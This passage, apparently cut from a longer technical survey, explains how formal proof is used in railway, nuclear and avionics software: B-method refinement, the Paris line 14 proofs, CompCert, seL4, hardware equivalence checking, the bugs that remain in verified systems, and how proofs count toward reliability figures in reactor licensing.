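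In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of AI-written programs with the correct outputs in every cycle and found 157 failures. Checking only every fifth cycle would have missed 34 of them. A model checker avoids this problem because it covers every cycle of its model, but it still checks only the properties that someone has written down. Chen and colleagues propose a system that generates several candidate programs and chooses between them using tests written in a separate session of the language model. This keeps a mistake in the program from carrying directly into the tests. The program and tests may still share the same misinterpretation of an ambiguous requirement, and one way to detect this is to run the program in a simulated plant.

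## Building the program and its proof together

In the B method, engineers build a program by refinement, proving each step as they go. This differs from the work of VTT's analysts, who check other people's designs, and of the verifiers at Darlington and Sizewell B, who checked finished code. The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial devised B in the 1980s, and its main users have been builders of metro systems.

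### Refining a train door

Suppose a train's doors may be open only while the train is standing still. The engineer starts with an abstract machine, which in B means a set of variables together with the operations that can change them. Here the variables are *doors* and *speed*. The doors start closed and the speed starts at 0. The invariant, a condition that must hold in every state, is:

*doors* = open ⇒ *speed* = 0

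Two operations change the variables:

```
open_doors:  if speed = 0 then doors := open
drive(v):    if doors = closed then speed := v
```

For simplicity, this program sets the speed directly. A real controller would read the speed from sensors and send commands to the motors and brakes.

As *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020) explains, the proof obligations are that the starting state satisfies the invariant and that every operation preserves it. The starting state is fine because the doors are closed. For each operation, the engineer may assume that the invariant holds beforehand and must prove that it holds afterwards. The tool forms the statement to prove by putting the new values into the invariant. When `open_doors` opens the doors, it becomes

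open = open ⇒ *speed* = 0

which reduces to *speed* = 0, and the operation's own condition guarantees that. Without the condition the proof would fail, because a train doing 40 km/h with closed doors also satisfies the invariant. For `drive`, the statement is *doors* = open ⇒ *v* = 0, which is true because the operation acts only when the doors are closed. An engineer thinking only about how doors open could easily forget this second condition, and the train could then pull away with its doors open.

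The next version is closer to a real program. A bit called *door_bit* replaces *doors*, and a flag called *stopped* saves other routines from having to examine the speed. The engineer writes a linking invariant to relate the two versions:

(*door_bit* = 1 ⇔ *doors* = open) ∧ (*stopped* = 1 ⇔ *speed* = 0)

The concrete operations are:

```
open_doors:  if stopped = 1 then door_bit := 1
drive(v):    if door_bit = 0 then speed := v
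```

The engineer must now prove that if the two versions are linked before an operation, they can still be linked after it. `open_doors` passes because if *stopped* is 1, the speed is 0 and both versions open the doors, and if *stopped* is 0, neither does anything. `drive` fails because if the train is standing with its doors closed and the program calls `drive(40)`, the speed becomes 40 but *stopped* is still 1. A later call to `open_doors` would then open the doors at 40 km/h. The engineer fixes this by making `drive` set *stopped* to 1 when *v* is 0, and to 0 otherwise. The proof fails at `drive`, where the mistake is, even though the accident would happen in `open_doors`.

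In symbols, let [S]P mean that P is certain to hold after operation S. Let I be the abstract invariant, J the linking invariant, A the abstract operation and C the concrete one. The obligation is:

I ∧ J ⇒ [C] ¬[A] ¬J

¬[A]¬J means that A is not certain to break the link, so at least one possible outcome of A preserves it. This form is needed because an abstract operation may allow several outcomes, and the program has to match only one of them. The railway engineers whom Craigen and colleagues interviewed found refinement obligations the hardest to prove because of this double negation.

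Once these proofs succeed, the concrete program also satisfies the safety rule. If *door_bit* is 1, then *doors* is open, so the speed is 0. Engineers continue refining until they reach B0, a restricted form of B with no sets or quantifiers such as "for all" (Leuschel, 2024, *Programming in B*). A translator then turns the B0 code into an ordinary language such as Ada or C.

### SACEM and Paris line 14

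The railways came to B through SACEM, a train-protection system whose engineers did the proof after writing the code. SACEM was built for line A of the RER, the Paris regional railway, and was the first French railway system in which software had a safety-critical role. It cut the interval between trains from 2 minutes 30 seconds to 2 minutes, which avoided the need to build another line.

According to Craigen and colleagues, the builders first wrote preconditions and postconditions for each procedure by hand and proved the code against them. This exposed bugs, some of them safety-critical, but it was very cumbersome and left them with three sets of proven software that might not be consistent with one another. A team of ten therefore wrote a new specification in B from the top down, while other engineers worked upwards from the procedures until the two descriptions met. The proof covered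 only the main functions, and the engineers used simulation for timing because B could not express it.

Craigen and colleagues report that the new specification revealed 15 to 20 differences. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2017), by Bonvoisin, a safety manager at the Paris transport authority RATP, reports about 20 unsafe scenarios, all corrected before the system entered service. The two accounts probably describe the same findings, but they disagree about the size of the program. Bonvoisin gives more than 60,000 lines, while Craigen and colleagues give about 15,000, of which 9,000 were verified.

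The builders concluded that refining the specification during development would be more efficient. RATP helped turn B into an industrial method, with a tool called Atelier B. Matra Transport used B for line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in 1998. The line's computers divide the track into blocks and give each automatic train a target, a point that it must not pass. The software must not set a target beyond another train.

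Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, report that the safety-critical software was about 115,000 lines of B. Matra proved all 27,800 proof obligations it generated. The resulting code and data were 150,000 lines of Ada. Matra dropped its unit and integration tests and kept only tests of complete functions.

Boulanger and Gallardo do not say what share of the obligations the tool proved automatically. For a train-control project of similar size, *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that the tool proved 83% of 23,000 obligations automatically and that people had to guide the proofs of the rest. The engineers also gave the prover 3,000 extra mathematical rules. These rules need proofs too, because a false rule could allow the tool to accept a false obligation. People had to prove 15% of the added rules by hand. In the mailing-list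 discussion *Scalability of Formal Methods*, a practitioner who signs himself david reports that later studies found errors in 20 of 274 prover rules. He adds that the errors were minor and had never led the tool to accept a false obligation.

### What the line 14 proofs did not cover

RATP validated the software separately from Matra, using its own models and more than 5,000 tests on a simulated railway. Boulanger and Gallardo report that this work produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions of three applications. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

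The anomalies do not mean the proofs were wrong. Some may have come from errors in the specification, and others may have been in versions that Matra had not finished proving. Boulanger and Gallardo do not sort them by cause.

*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999), written by Matra's engineers, presents the project as a successful application of the B method. *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro*, published by CLEARSY, the company that sells Atelier B, claims more than 25 years of reliability. This may well be true, but RATP tested the software extensively before it carried passengers, so the proofs cannot be the only reason for its reliability.

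The proofs also depended on correct data about the line. Matra wrote one generic program and supplied the positions of blocks, points and detectors separately. The B model included assumptions about these data, and the proof would not apply to any section of track whose data broke them. Matra used a tool to generate each computer's data from a common database. RATP built a tool that reconstructed the track description from the generated data and compared it with the original. This comparison alone revealed "a great many errors". RATP also checked the data against safety rules written in the language of set theory.

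### Railway use since line 14

Leuschel now lists data checking as one of the three main uses of B, along with software development and the analysis of whole systems. Siemens, which took over Matra's business, has adapted the line 14 product for many other lines, including, recently, line 4 in Paris. *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Essamé and Dollé, 2006) describes Siemens's work on New York's Canarsie line. Alstom uses B to generate code for its U400 system, which runs on around 100 metro lines. These lines all use versions of one product, so they are not 100 independent tests of the method. The programs have also grown. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) describes a train controller with about 500,000 lines of B and 160,000 proof obligations.

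RATP also tried B on interlockings, the equipment that prevents signals and points from setting up conflicting routes. Bonvoisin reports that B was too far from signalling engineers' usual skills and that no supplier was using it for interlockings. RATP chose a graphical notation with model checking instead.

Since 2010, RATP has also run its own proofs on its suppliers' finished software, in several programming languages. Its tools use k-induction, which extends bounded model checking to runs of any length. To prove that *p* always holds, the tool shows two things:

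- *p* holds in the first *k* states of every run.
- Whenever *p* holds in *k* consecutive states, it also holds in the next state.

Bonvoisin says these checks reveal unexpected unsafe scenarios and are quick to repeat after a change. The proof is done after the code is written, which Lawford and Wassyng blamed for the cost at Darlington. RATP's experience gives some support to the other explanation, from Craigen and colleagues, that much of the cost came from doing the proofs by hand.

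### SCADE and SPARK

Several of the train controllers that RATP checked were written in SCADE, a commercial tool in which engineers draw control software as block diagrams. Airbus has used it for flight controls, and nuclear suppliers for reactor protection. SCADE uses a synchronous language, in which a program is a set of equations that the computer evaluates once per cycle. The trip with a deadband from the section on tables becomes a single equation:

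```
trip = if x >= 10.0 then true
       else if x <= 9.8 then false
       else (true -> pre trip)
```

Here `pre trip` means the signal's value in the previous cycle, and `true ->` supplies a value for the first cycle, which has no previous one. The tool rejects an equation that lacks a needed starting value, or a signal that depends on itself within the same cycle. The generated programs, like the Airbus code that Astrée analysed, are simple enough to suit model checking and abstract interpretation.

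A code generator turns the diagram into C. A generator is "qualified" when its developer has given the authorities enough evidence about how it was built and tested that people need not compare the C with the diagram line by line. Qualification does not prove that the generator is correct, and a qualified generator will still carry errors in the diagram into the C. RATP therefore checks the safety properties of SCADE models, and its tools can also prove that the generated code is equivalent to the model.

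Framatome has its own software tools for TELEPERM XS, its reactor protection platform. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes the role of verification at each stage, including the final compiler, which has its own correctness proof.

SPARK takes a different approach and lets programmers write the code themselves. It is a restricted version of the Ada language, in which each routine can carry a contract stating what must be true before and after it runs:

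```
procedure Open_Doors
  with Pre  => Speed = 0,
       Post => Doors = Open and Speed = 0;
```

The prover assumes the precondition while it checks the body of `Open_Doors`. Wherever another routine calls `Open_Doors`, the prover must prove that the speed is 0 at that point. If the caller relied on an outdated *stopped* flag, as in the B example, the proof would fail at the call.

These contracts resemble the conditions that analysts wrote for MALPAS at Sizewell B, but programmers can write them along with the code, while they still know what each routine is for. SPARK also leaves out features of Ada that make programs hard to analyse, such as functions that change other variables as a side effect. Programmers still have to supply invariants for many loops, but they can choose how much to prove. For example, they can prove the whole program free of overflow and write full contracts only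 for the most important routines. B requires more work at the start, because engineers have to build the abstract versions before they have any code.

### HARDENS

The US software company Galois combined several of these methods in HARDENS, a project for the NRC. It built a demonstration reactor trip system, including software and hardware, and presented it to the NRC in October 2022. Most of what is known about the project comes from Galois. Galois' *HARDENS*, the project's public code repository, describes a series of specifications that begins in precise English and becomes more formal. The central one is an executable model of the whole system in Cryptol, a specification language.

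| Part | What Galois reports |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Written in FRET; proved consistent, complete and possible to satisfy |
| Cryptol model | Checked and proved against the requirements |
| A few critical components | Generated from the model as C code and as circuit designs |
| C code for these components, generated and handwritten | Proved to match the model and each other |
| Processor | Proved to follow the specification of its instruction set |
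| Chip containing the processors | Tested |
| Whole system | Tested in simulation, with tests generated from the model; tests on the full hardware still to come |

Galois used the generated and handwritten versions of a component for redundancy. If a compiler mishandled one, the other might still work. But both follow the same Cryptol model, so they would share any mistake in it, unlike Darlington's two separately designed shutdown systems.

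The project's status is also less clear than its publicity suggests. Galois' *Demonstrating Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Power Plant Systems* calls the system the world's most advanced of its kind and lists a three-core chip among its "formally assured hardware". The repository describes that chip as a sketched design that Galois had not yet built, and claims only testing for it. Some of the repository's text predates the final delivery, so Galois may have built the chip later. The same publicity opens with the danger of attackers taking over a plant, but Kiniry, who led the project, says in *High Assurance Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Safety (HARDENS)* that it did not include security engineering.

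The NRC treated HARDENS as research. *Correct-by-Construction Reactor Protection Systems*, by five NRC staff members (Birla, Carte and colleagues, 2024), explains why they were interested. Plant operators complain that the review of digital protection systems takes too long and costs too much, and that its outcome is uncertain. The NRC is investigating whether developers could provide enough assurance faster and more cheaply by producing evidence at each step of refinement. Birla and colleagues think this could work partly because the logic of a reactor trip is simple. They say this premise still has to be validated and acknowledge that it runs against popular belief.

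A team funded by DARPA, the US military research agency, then arranged the HARDENS evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This exposed gaps, mostly in supporting evidence, and the NRC began research to fill them. Two teams in another DARPA programme, PROVERS, planned small case studies using HARDENS. Birla and colleagues hoped that PROVERS would make the methods easier to use, because engineers in the nuclear industry may find them difficult. They also warned that the usual hazard analyses do not reliably find every design deficiency. HARDENS is still a demonstrator, and the NRC's interest in it does not mean that it is licensed.

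A more recent case study, *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods* (O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues, 2025), tested whether ordinary engineers could work this way. Professional software engineers used commercially supported tools to work on a control problem posed by Abrial. They wrote system requirements in structured English, then developed formal software requirements, a design and code, using independent tools for automatic verification. O'Halloran and colleagues discuss proving the final machine code only as a possibility.

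## Compilers, operating-system kernels and chips under the verified program

Engineers usually prove properties of source code or a block diagram, but the processor runs machine code that a compiler produces from the program. An operating system may also control the program's memory and running time, and a chip carries out the instructions. A fault in any of these layers can make a correct program misbehave. Engineers can leave the layers in the trusted base or prove something about them too.

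### What CompCert's theorem states

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning. In *CompCert*, Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) describe the compiler as a chain of 20 passes through 11 intermediate languages. The developers defined the exact meaning of each language, proved each pass separately in the theorem prover Rocq (then called Coq), and combined the proofs.

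The theorem is about observable behaviour, which means a program's inputs and outputs and whether it stops, runs forever or fails. Let Beh(P) be the set of behaviours that the rules of C allow for a source program P. If CompCert compiles P into Q without reporting an error, then

for every *b* in Beh(Q) there is a *b*′ in Beh(P) such that *b* = *b*′, or *b* improves on *b*′.

"Improves on" means that *b* replaces something undefined in *b*′ with something more definite. Suppose a program keeps pressure readings in positions 0 to 3 of a four-element array and then writes a fifth to position 4. C doesn't define what this write does, so the theorem still holds if the write lands in unused memory, if it overwrites the address where the processor should continue after the routine, or if the compiler deletes it because nothing reads the array afterwards.

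If the source program never does anything undefined, every behaviour of the compiled program is also a behaviour of the source, so a property proved for all behaviours of the source also holds for the compiled program. Kästner and colleagues therefore use Astrée, the analyser that Airbus used, alongside the CompCert compiler to show that the source has no undefined behaviour.

The proof leaves out the preprocessor, parts of the parser, and the assembler and linker that produce the final file. It also does not cover execution speed, because the behaviours in the theorem do not include timing.

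Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs with no undefined behaviour and compiles each one with several compilers. If the compiled programs give different results, at least one compiler is wrong. The team reported more than 325 bugs across all the compilers. In CompCert they found errors in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes their finding that the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 produced no wrong code in about six processor-years of testing. This is strong evidence for the value of the proof, since the same kind of testing exposed optimiser errors in every other compiler.

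### Qualifying a compiler for nuclear use

Safety standards require tool qualification, meaning evidence that a tool is fit for its job, but they don't require a compiler to be proven correct. The general standard IEC 61508 has three classes of tool. T1 tools, such as text editors, cannot affect the finished program by themselves. T2 tools, such as test tools, can miss a fault but cannot introduce one. T3 tools, such as compilers, can introduce a fault. According to AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert and Astrée, a T3 tool needs evidence from experience or validation that it meets its specification, and each new version has to be qualified again.

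The German engine maker MTU used CompCert for the controller of its emergency diesel generators, which supply nuclear plants with power if the grid fails. The controller keeps the engine at the required speed, or at a standstill when it should not run. MTU had previously used an ordinary compiler with optimisation switched off. New compiler bugs kept appearing, and engineers had to assess each one and sometimes change their code. Kästner and colleagues describe how MTU qualified the new chain of tools:

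| Stage | Tool | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | GCC, an ordinary compiler | Tests of the few features that MTU's coding rules allow |
| C to assembly code | CompCert | The proof, plus a public test suite for what it leaves out |
| Assembling and linking | GCC | A tool called Valex compares the final machine code with CompCert's output |

Valex performs translation validation, which checks each output of a translator instead of proving that the translator is always correct. The comparison of source code with the contents of memory chips at Sizewell B used the same idea.

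With CompCert, MTU felt able to turn on compiler optimisation. The estimated worst-case processor load fell by about 28%, and the program needed about 40% less stack memory. CompCert's developers, its vendor and MTU co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent assessment, but MTU did have a real product to certify.

Framatome's TELEPERM XS platform also uses the proven compiler CompCert to compile C generated from block diagrams. The generated C often has thousands of small copying instructions in a row, for which CompCert produced code about twice as large and slow as GCC's, according to *Certified Translation in TXS Core* (Kreckel and Bérard, 2026). Kreckel and Bérard removed this difference by adding an optimisation, which they proved correct in Rocq. The change also replaced an unproven part of the compiler with a simpler, proven one.

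### What seL4 proves

An operating-system kernel controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. seL4 is a very small kernel of about 10,000 lines of C. In 2009 its developers completed a proof, in the theorem prover Isabelle, that the C code refines the kernel's specification, meaning that it does only what the specification allows. Further proofs show that the kernel can prevent one program from changing another's data (integrity) or obtaining that data (confidentiality) without permission.

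A permission in seL4 is called a capability and refers to one object, such as a piece of memory or a communication channel. Suppose a display program and a trip program share a processor. If the display program has no capability that lets it change the trip program's data, and no way to obtain one, then no sequence of kernel calls will let it do so, even if an attacker controls the display program. But if the designer gives it such a capability by mistake, the kernel will allow the change, as its specification requires.

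The proofs do not all cover the same processors. This table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with newer announcements in its *seL4 News*:

| Processor | C code meets the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches the C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved for one configuration | Proved for one configuration |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved; confidentiality completed in 2026 | Not listed |
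| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Sources differ |
| 64-bit Intel | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |

*The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that created the kernel, claims the machine-code proof for RISC-V, but the seL4 Foundation lists that proof only for 32-bit Arm. The RISC-V and Intel proofs the Foundation lists also leave out the "fast path", a quicker routine for common operations.

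In 2026 the company Proofcraft finished verifying the C code of a real-time version of seL4 on RISC-V. This version can limit how much processor time each program uses. The equivalent proof for 64-bit Arm is still under way. All the proofs are for a single processor core (Heiser 2026, *seL4*), although most modern processors have several.

### A crash in a verified kernel

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the seL4 kernel's proofs assume is correct, including about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and the hardware. The proofs also assume that devices that write to memory directly are absent or behave correctly. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, in which one program learns a secret by measuring how long something takes.

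One of these assumptions failed in 2026. Processors keep copies of recently used memory in a cache, which the kernel sometimes has to clear or update. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (22 July 2026) reports that on 32-bit Arm, a program with enough capabilities could request this for memory that was no longer mapped. The kernel did not check whether the memory was mapped, so the whole system crashed. The fault affected every earlier version, including the verified ones, because the proof assumes cache operations work correctly.

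The Foundation also says that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. The two statements are compatible, but a user whose system has crashed may not care whether the fault was in the verified code. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that verification implies there can be no kernel crashes, which is true only if the proof's assumptions hold.

A list of assumptions helps people decide where to look. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited code outside the proofs and fixed several security problems, some of which the AI company Anthropic had reported.

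### Proofs about chips

The C proof assumes that the processor follows its instruction set. Chip designers describe a circuit in a hardware description language, and software turns the description into logic gates. Equivalence checking shows that the gates compute the same result as the description.

Take a circuit that should trip a reactor when at least two of three channels, *a*, *b* and *c*, vote for it:

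(*a* ∧ *b*) ∨ (*a* ∧ *c*) ∨ (*b* ∧ *c*)

Suppose the software reduces the number of gates by producing *a* ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*). The checker uses a SAT solver to search for inputs that make the two formulas differ. The solver returns *a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c* = 1, where two channels vote for a trip but the smaller circuit outputs 0. The correct simplification is (*a* ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*)) ∨ (*b* ∧ *c*), for which the solver finds no difference. If the circuits have memory, the checker can pair their storage elements and compare the formulas that set the next values in each pair.

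Both versions could still contain the same design error. Property checking looks for such errors by applying model checking to the circuit, much as VTT does with control logic.

In 1994, users found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong because five entries were missing from a table in its division circuit. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel set aside $475 million, mostly to replace chips, and later made formal proof a regular part of its work on arithmetic circuits.

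The avionics company Rockwell Collins was already trying proof on a processor of its own, the AAMP5. Miller, in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, explains that each instruction *I* ran as a sequence of smaller internal steps, *i*₁ to *i*ₙ. For each instruction, the engineers had to prove

abs(*i*ₙ(…*i*₁(*m*))) = *I*(abs(*m*)).

Here *m* is the full internal state of the chip, and abs reduces it to what a programmer can see. Running the internal steps and then applying abs must give the same result as applying the instruction's definition. Writing the specification exposed two real errors, and the proofs exposed two others that the company had planted as a test. This gave Miller high confidence that the internal program was correct, though the team had completed proofs for only eleven of the 209 instructions.

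### Why some reactor systems avoid processors

Some reactor systems use programmable logic chips, such as field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Such a chip can perform a safety function without an operating system or stored program. Separate functions can have separate circuits, so one cannot delay another. This removes several layers from the trusted base, but the software that turns the design into a circuit needs checking, as a compiler would.

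These chips can also provide diversity, since they are unlikely to share a fault with software. At Olkiluoto 3, programmable logic decides which command takes priority when several systems send orders to the same pump or valve. The plant uses two different modules for this, and *Practical applications of model checking in the Finnish nuclear industry* (Pakonen, Tahvonen and colleagues, 2017) describes how VTT checked both. One design was a block diagram, and the other was about 2,500 lines of a hardware description language, which the analysts translated by hand. The second model had about 10²⁰ states, yet each property took seconds to check. VTT also joined both models to a model of the protection system to check how they worked together, for example during periodic tests.

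### Where bugs remain in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three verified systems that each run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Some made servers crash or return wrong results to clients. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and, most often, the interfaces between verified and unverified code. The researchers found none in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate.

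A newer experiment had a similar result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes tests of lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in the theorem prover Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing data under a gigabyte returns the original. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they exposed two faults in code the proofs did not cover.

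One bug was in the unverified code that reads archive files. The code used the size stated in a file's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requested 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If *n* was close to the largest number the computer could represent, the sum overflowed to a small number, and the program could write far past the end of the memory it received.

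All these results suggest that testers should concentrate on the edges of a proof.

### Using two tools on one proof obligation

Lawford and Wassyng do each proof with two different tools, in case one of them accepts a false statement. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives an example from Lean. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. When given a position far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, while its compiled version returned the whole original string. Trail of Bits used both versions to "prove" that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a few lines were enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

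Lean's small core checker was not at fault. The proof used an option that trusts compiled code, and Lean included this as an extra assumption in the list that users can request. Trail of Bits recommends checking that list and developing alternative checkers.

With two independently written tools, a false result is accepted only if both make a mistake on the same obligation. Isabelle can export its proofs to a separate small checker. The AAMP7G is a later Rockwell Collins processor that keeps secret and unclassified data apart. US National Security Agency evaluators compared the model of the chip with its internal program line by line, then reran the proof on their own trusted copy of the prover. The rerun protected them against a modified copy, but not against an error in the prover's design.

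Framatome applies the same principle to the step before CompCert. A generator turns each block diagram into C. A second program, written in a different language, checks that the C contains the same blocks and connections as the diagram, and that each block runs before any block that needs its output.

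## What a proof counts for when a regulator grants a licence

The regulator needs to know how likely a protection system is to fail when it is needed, which is usually measured as the probability of failure on demand. A value of one in a thousand means that the system fails to trip the reactor, on average, once in every thousand times it should. Testing can support such a figure up to a point, but a proof does not produce one, so regulators have had to work out how much a proof should count as evidence.

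### How far testing can go

Suppose a program fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability *p*. It passes *n* independent demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is 1% or less and the program still passes them all, the tester can claim with 99% confidence that the true failure probability is below *p*. The number of tests needed is

*n* ≥ ln 0.01 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 4.6 / *p*.

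This gives 4,603 tests without a failure for a claim of one failure in a thousand demands, and 46,050 for one in ten thousand. If each test simulates a five-minute emergency, 46,050 tests take 160 days on one test rig. A claim of one in a million would take 44 years.

*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), known as the common position, gives a similar figure of about 50,000 tests for a failure probability of one in ten thousand. It comes from the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, whose members are regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries. It adds that the tests must resemble real emergencies and be independent of one another, and that the tester must notice every failure. Realistic tests may need a plant simulator, which itself needs validation. If the program fails a test and engineers repair it, the count starts again, because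 the earlier tests were run on a different program.

Aircraft makers need much stronger claims, typically less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is a reasonable target, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. But nobody can run tests long enough to show that a system meets it. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for over a million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one.

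Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the way failures become rarer as engineers remove bugs, using a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six versions. The trend implied that engineers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach the aircraft target. Finding the last one would take 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute and tests ran a thousand times faster than that.

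Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an assessor should believe. If the assessor starts with no opinion and sees the program run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand. To be more confident than that, the assessor needs strong evidence from another source. The developer's track record is not enough, because by the same reasoning, the chance of another success after *n* successful projects and no failures is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes still leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next project falls short.

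A proof is a more promising source, but Littlewood and Strigini had two doubts about it. First, a proof can contain a mistake, and an assessor who learned of the mistake would still not know how often the program fails. Second, the proof relies on a model of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce the first problem but not the second. The test results for CompCert's proven passes suggest they were right about the first, and the A320's braking logic is an example of the second.

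### Two different systems

If one system cannot support a strong enough claim, engineers can add another of a different design. This approach, called diversity, protects against common-cause failure, in which one event or mistake makes several components fail together.

Sizewell B has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary one that uses no software, and either can trip the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that nobody thought it plausible to claim that the primary system's software was entirely correct. The primary system had to have a failure probability no worse than one in a thousand. That figure is modest for software that underwent the MALPAS analysis described earlier, and about 4,600 failure-free tests could support it.

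It is tempting to multiply the two systems' failure probabilities, so that two systems at one in a thousand give one in a million. But some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of emergencies are hard, and that each system fails on 10% of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each then fails once in a thousand demands overall. If they fail independently on the hard emergencies, both fail in 1% of that 1%, or once in ten thousand demands, which is a hundred times more often than multiplication suggests. In general, the probability that both fail is

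*p*₁ × *p*₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two systems' chances of failing on a given demand, and the covariance measures how far they find the same demands hard.

Butler and Finelli show how much depends on this term. In their example, three versions of a program run once per second and vote on each result, and each version is wrong once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in a hundred million hours. Without that assumption, its chance of failing in any given hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Engineers could measure the true value only by testing for joint failures, which would take as long as testing the whole system.

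Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that diversity brings some increase in reliability. It is hard to know how much a particular pair of systems gains, so the common position rules out building a strong claim from weak systems, such as claiming one failure in ten thousand demands from four systems that each fail once in ten.

Diverse systems can also share a mistake in their requirements. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system used whichever one it rated healthier. Both had known faults, and the one it chose could not send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and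 Rushby trace both problems to a mistaken idea of what made a control computer healthy.

A second protection system also causes more needless trips, since either system can shut the reactor down. These can happen at any time, while a missed trip does harm only in an emergency, which is rare.

### The probability that a program is perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way for a proof to contribute to the reliability figure of a system with two channels. Channel A is complex and fails on a demand with probability *p*_A. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its critical task. The probability that B is not perfect is *p*_B.

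The system misses a trip only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so a missed trip requires A to fail on that demand and B to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(missed trip) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here. A hard demand makes both channels more likely to fail, but it cannot make B more likely to be imperfect, because B was already either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrived.

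Perfection is a stronger property than correctness because it also requires the specification to be right. A proof is therefore one part of the evidence for perfection, along with checks of the specification and tests that found no failures.

In practice nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B, so assessors have to estimate them. Their estimates may be linked, because if A fails in testing, they may wonder whether the designers of both channels misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby cover such shared doubts with a separate term, C, the probability that something defeats both channels:

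P(missed trip) ≤ C + *p*_A × *p*_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for *p*_A and 10⁻² for *p*_B, which gives a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed trip in 50,000 demands. Showing this by testing the pair would take about 230,000 demands without a failure.

Half of that total comes from C. If a better proof reduced *p*_B a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁴, the total would fall only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. Beyond a certain point, then, effort is better spent on what the channels share, such as their requirements. The value of C comes from British practice, in which assessors commonly reject claims below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, whatever the evidence.

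An obvious objection is that *p*_B is itself a judgement, since there is no large collection of proven reactor programs from which to count the imperfect ones. Littlewood and Rushby admit that they have little idea what values assessors would choose, and say that the numbers represent beliefs. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* likewise says that the true failure probability is generally unknown, and that the assessment uses a probability the assessor calculates from the evidence. If one assessor reads a proof and chooses 10⁻¹ for *p*_B while another chooses 10⁻⁴, their results for the system differ by a factor of eleven.

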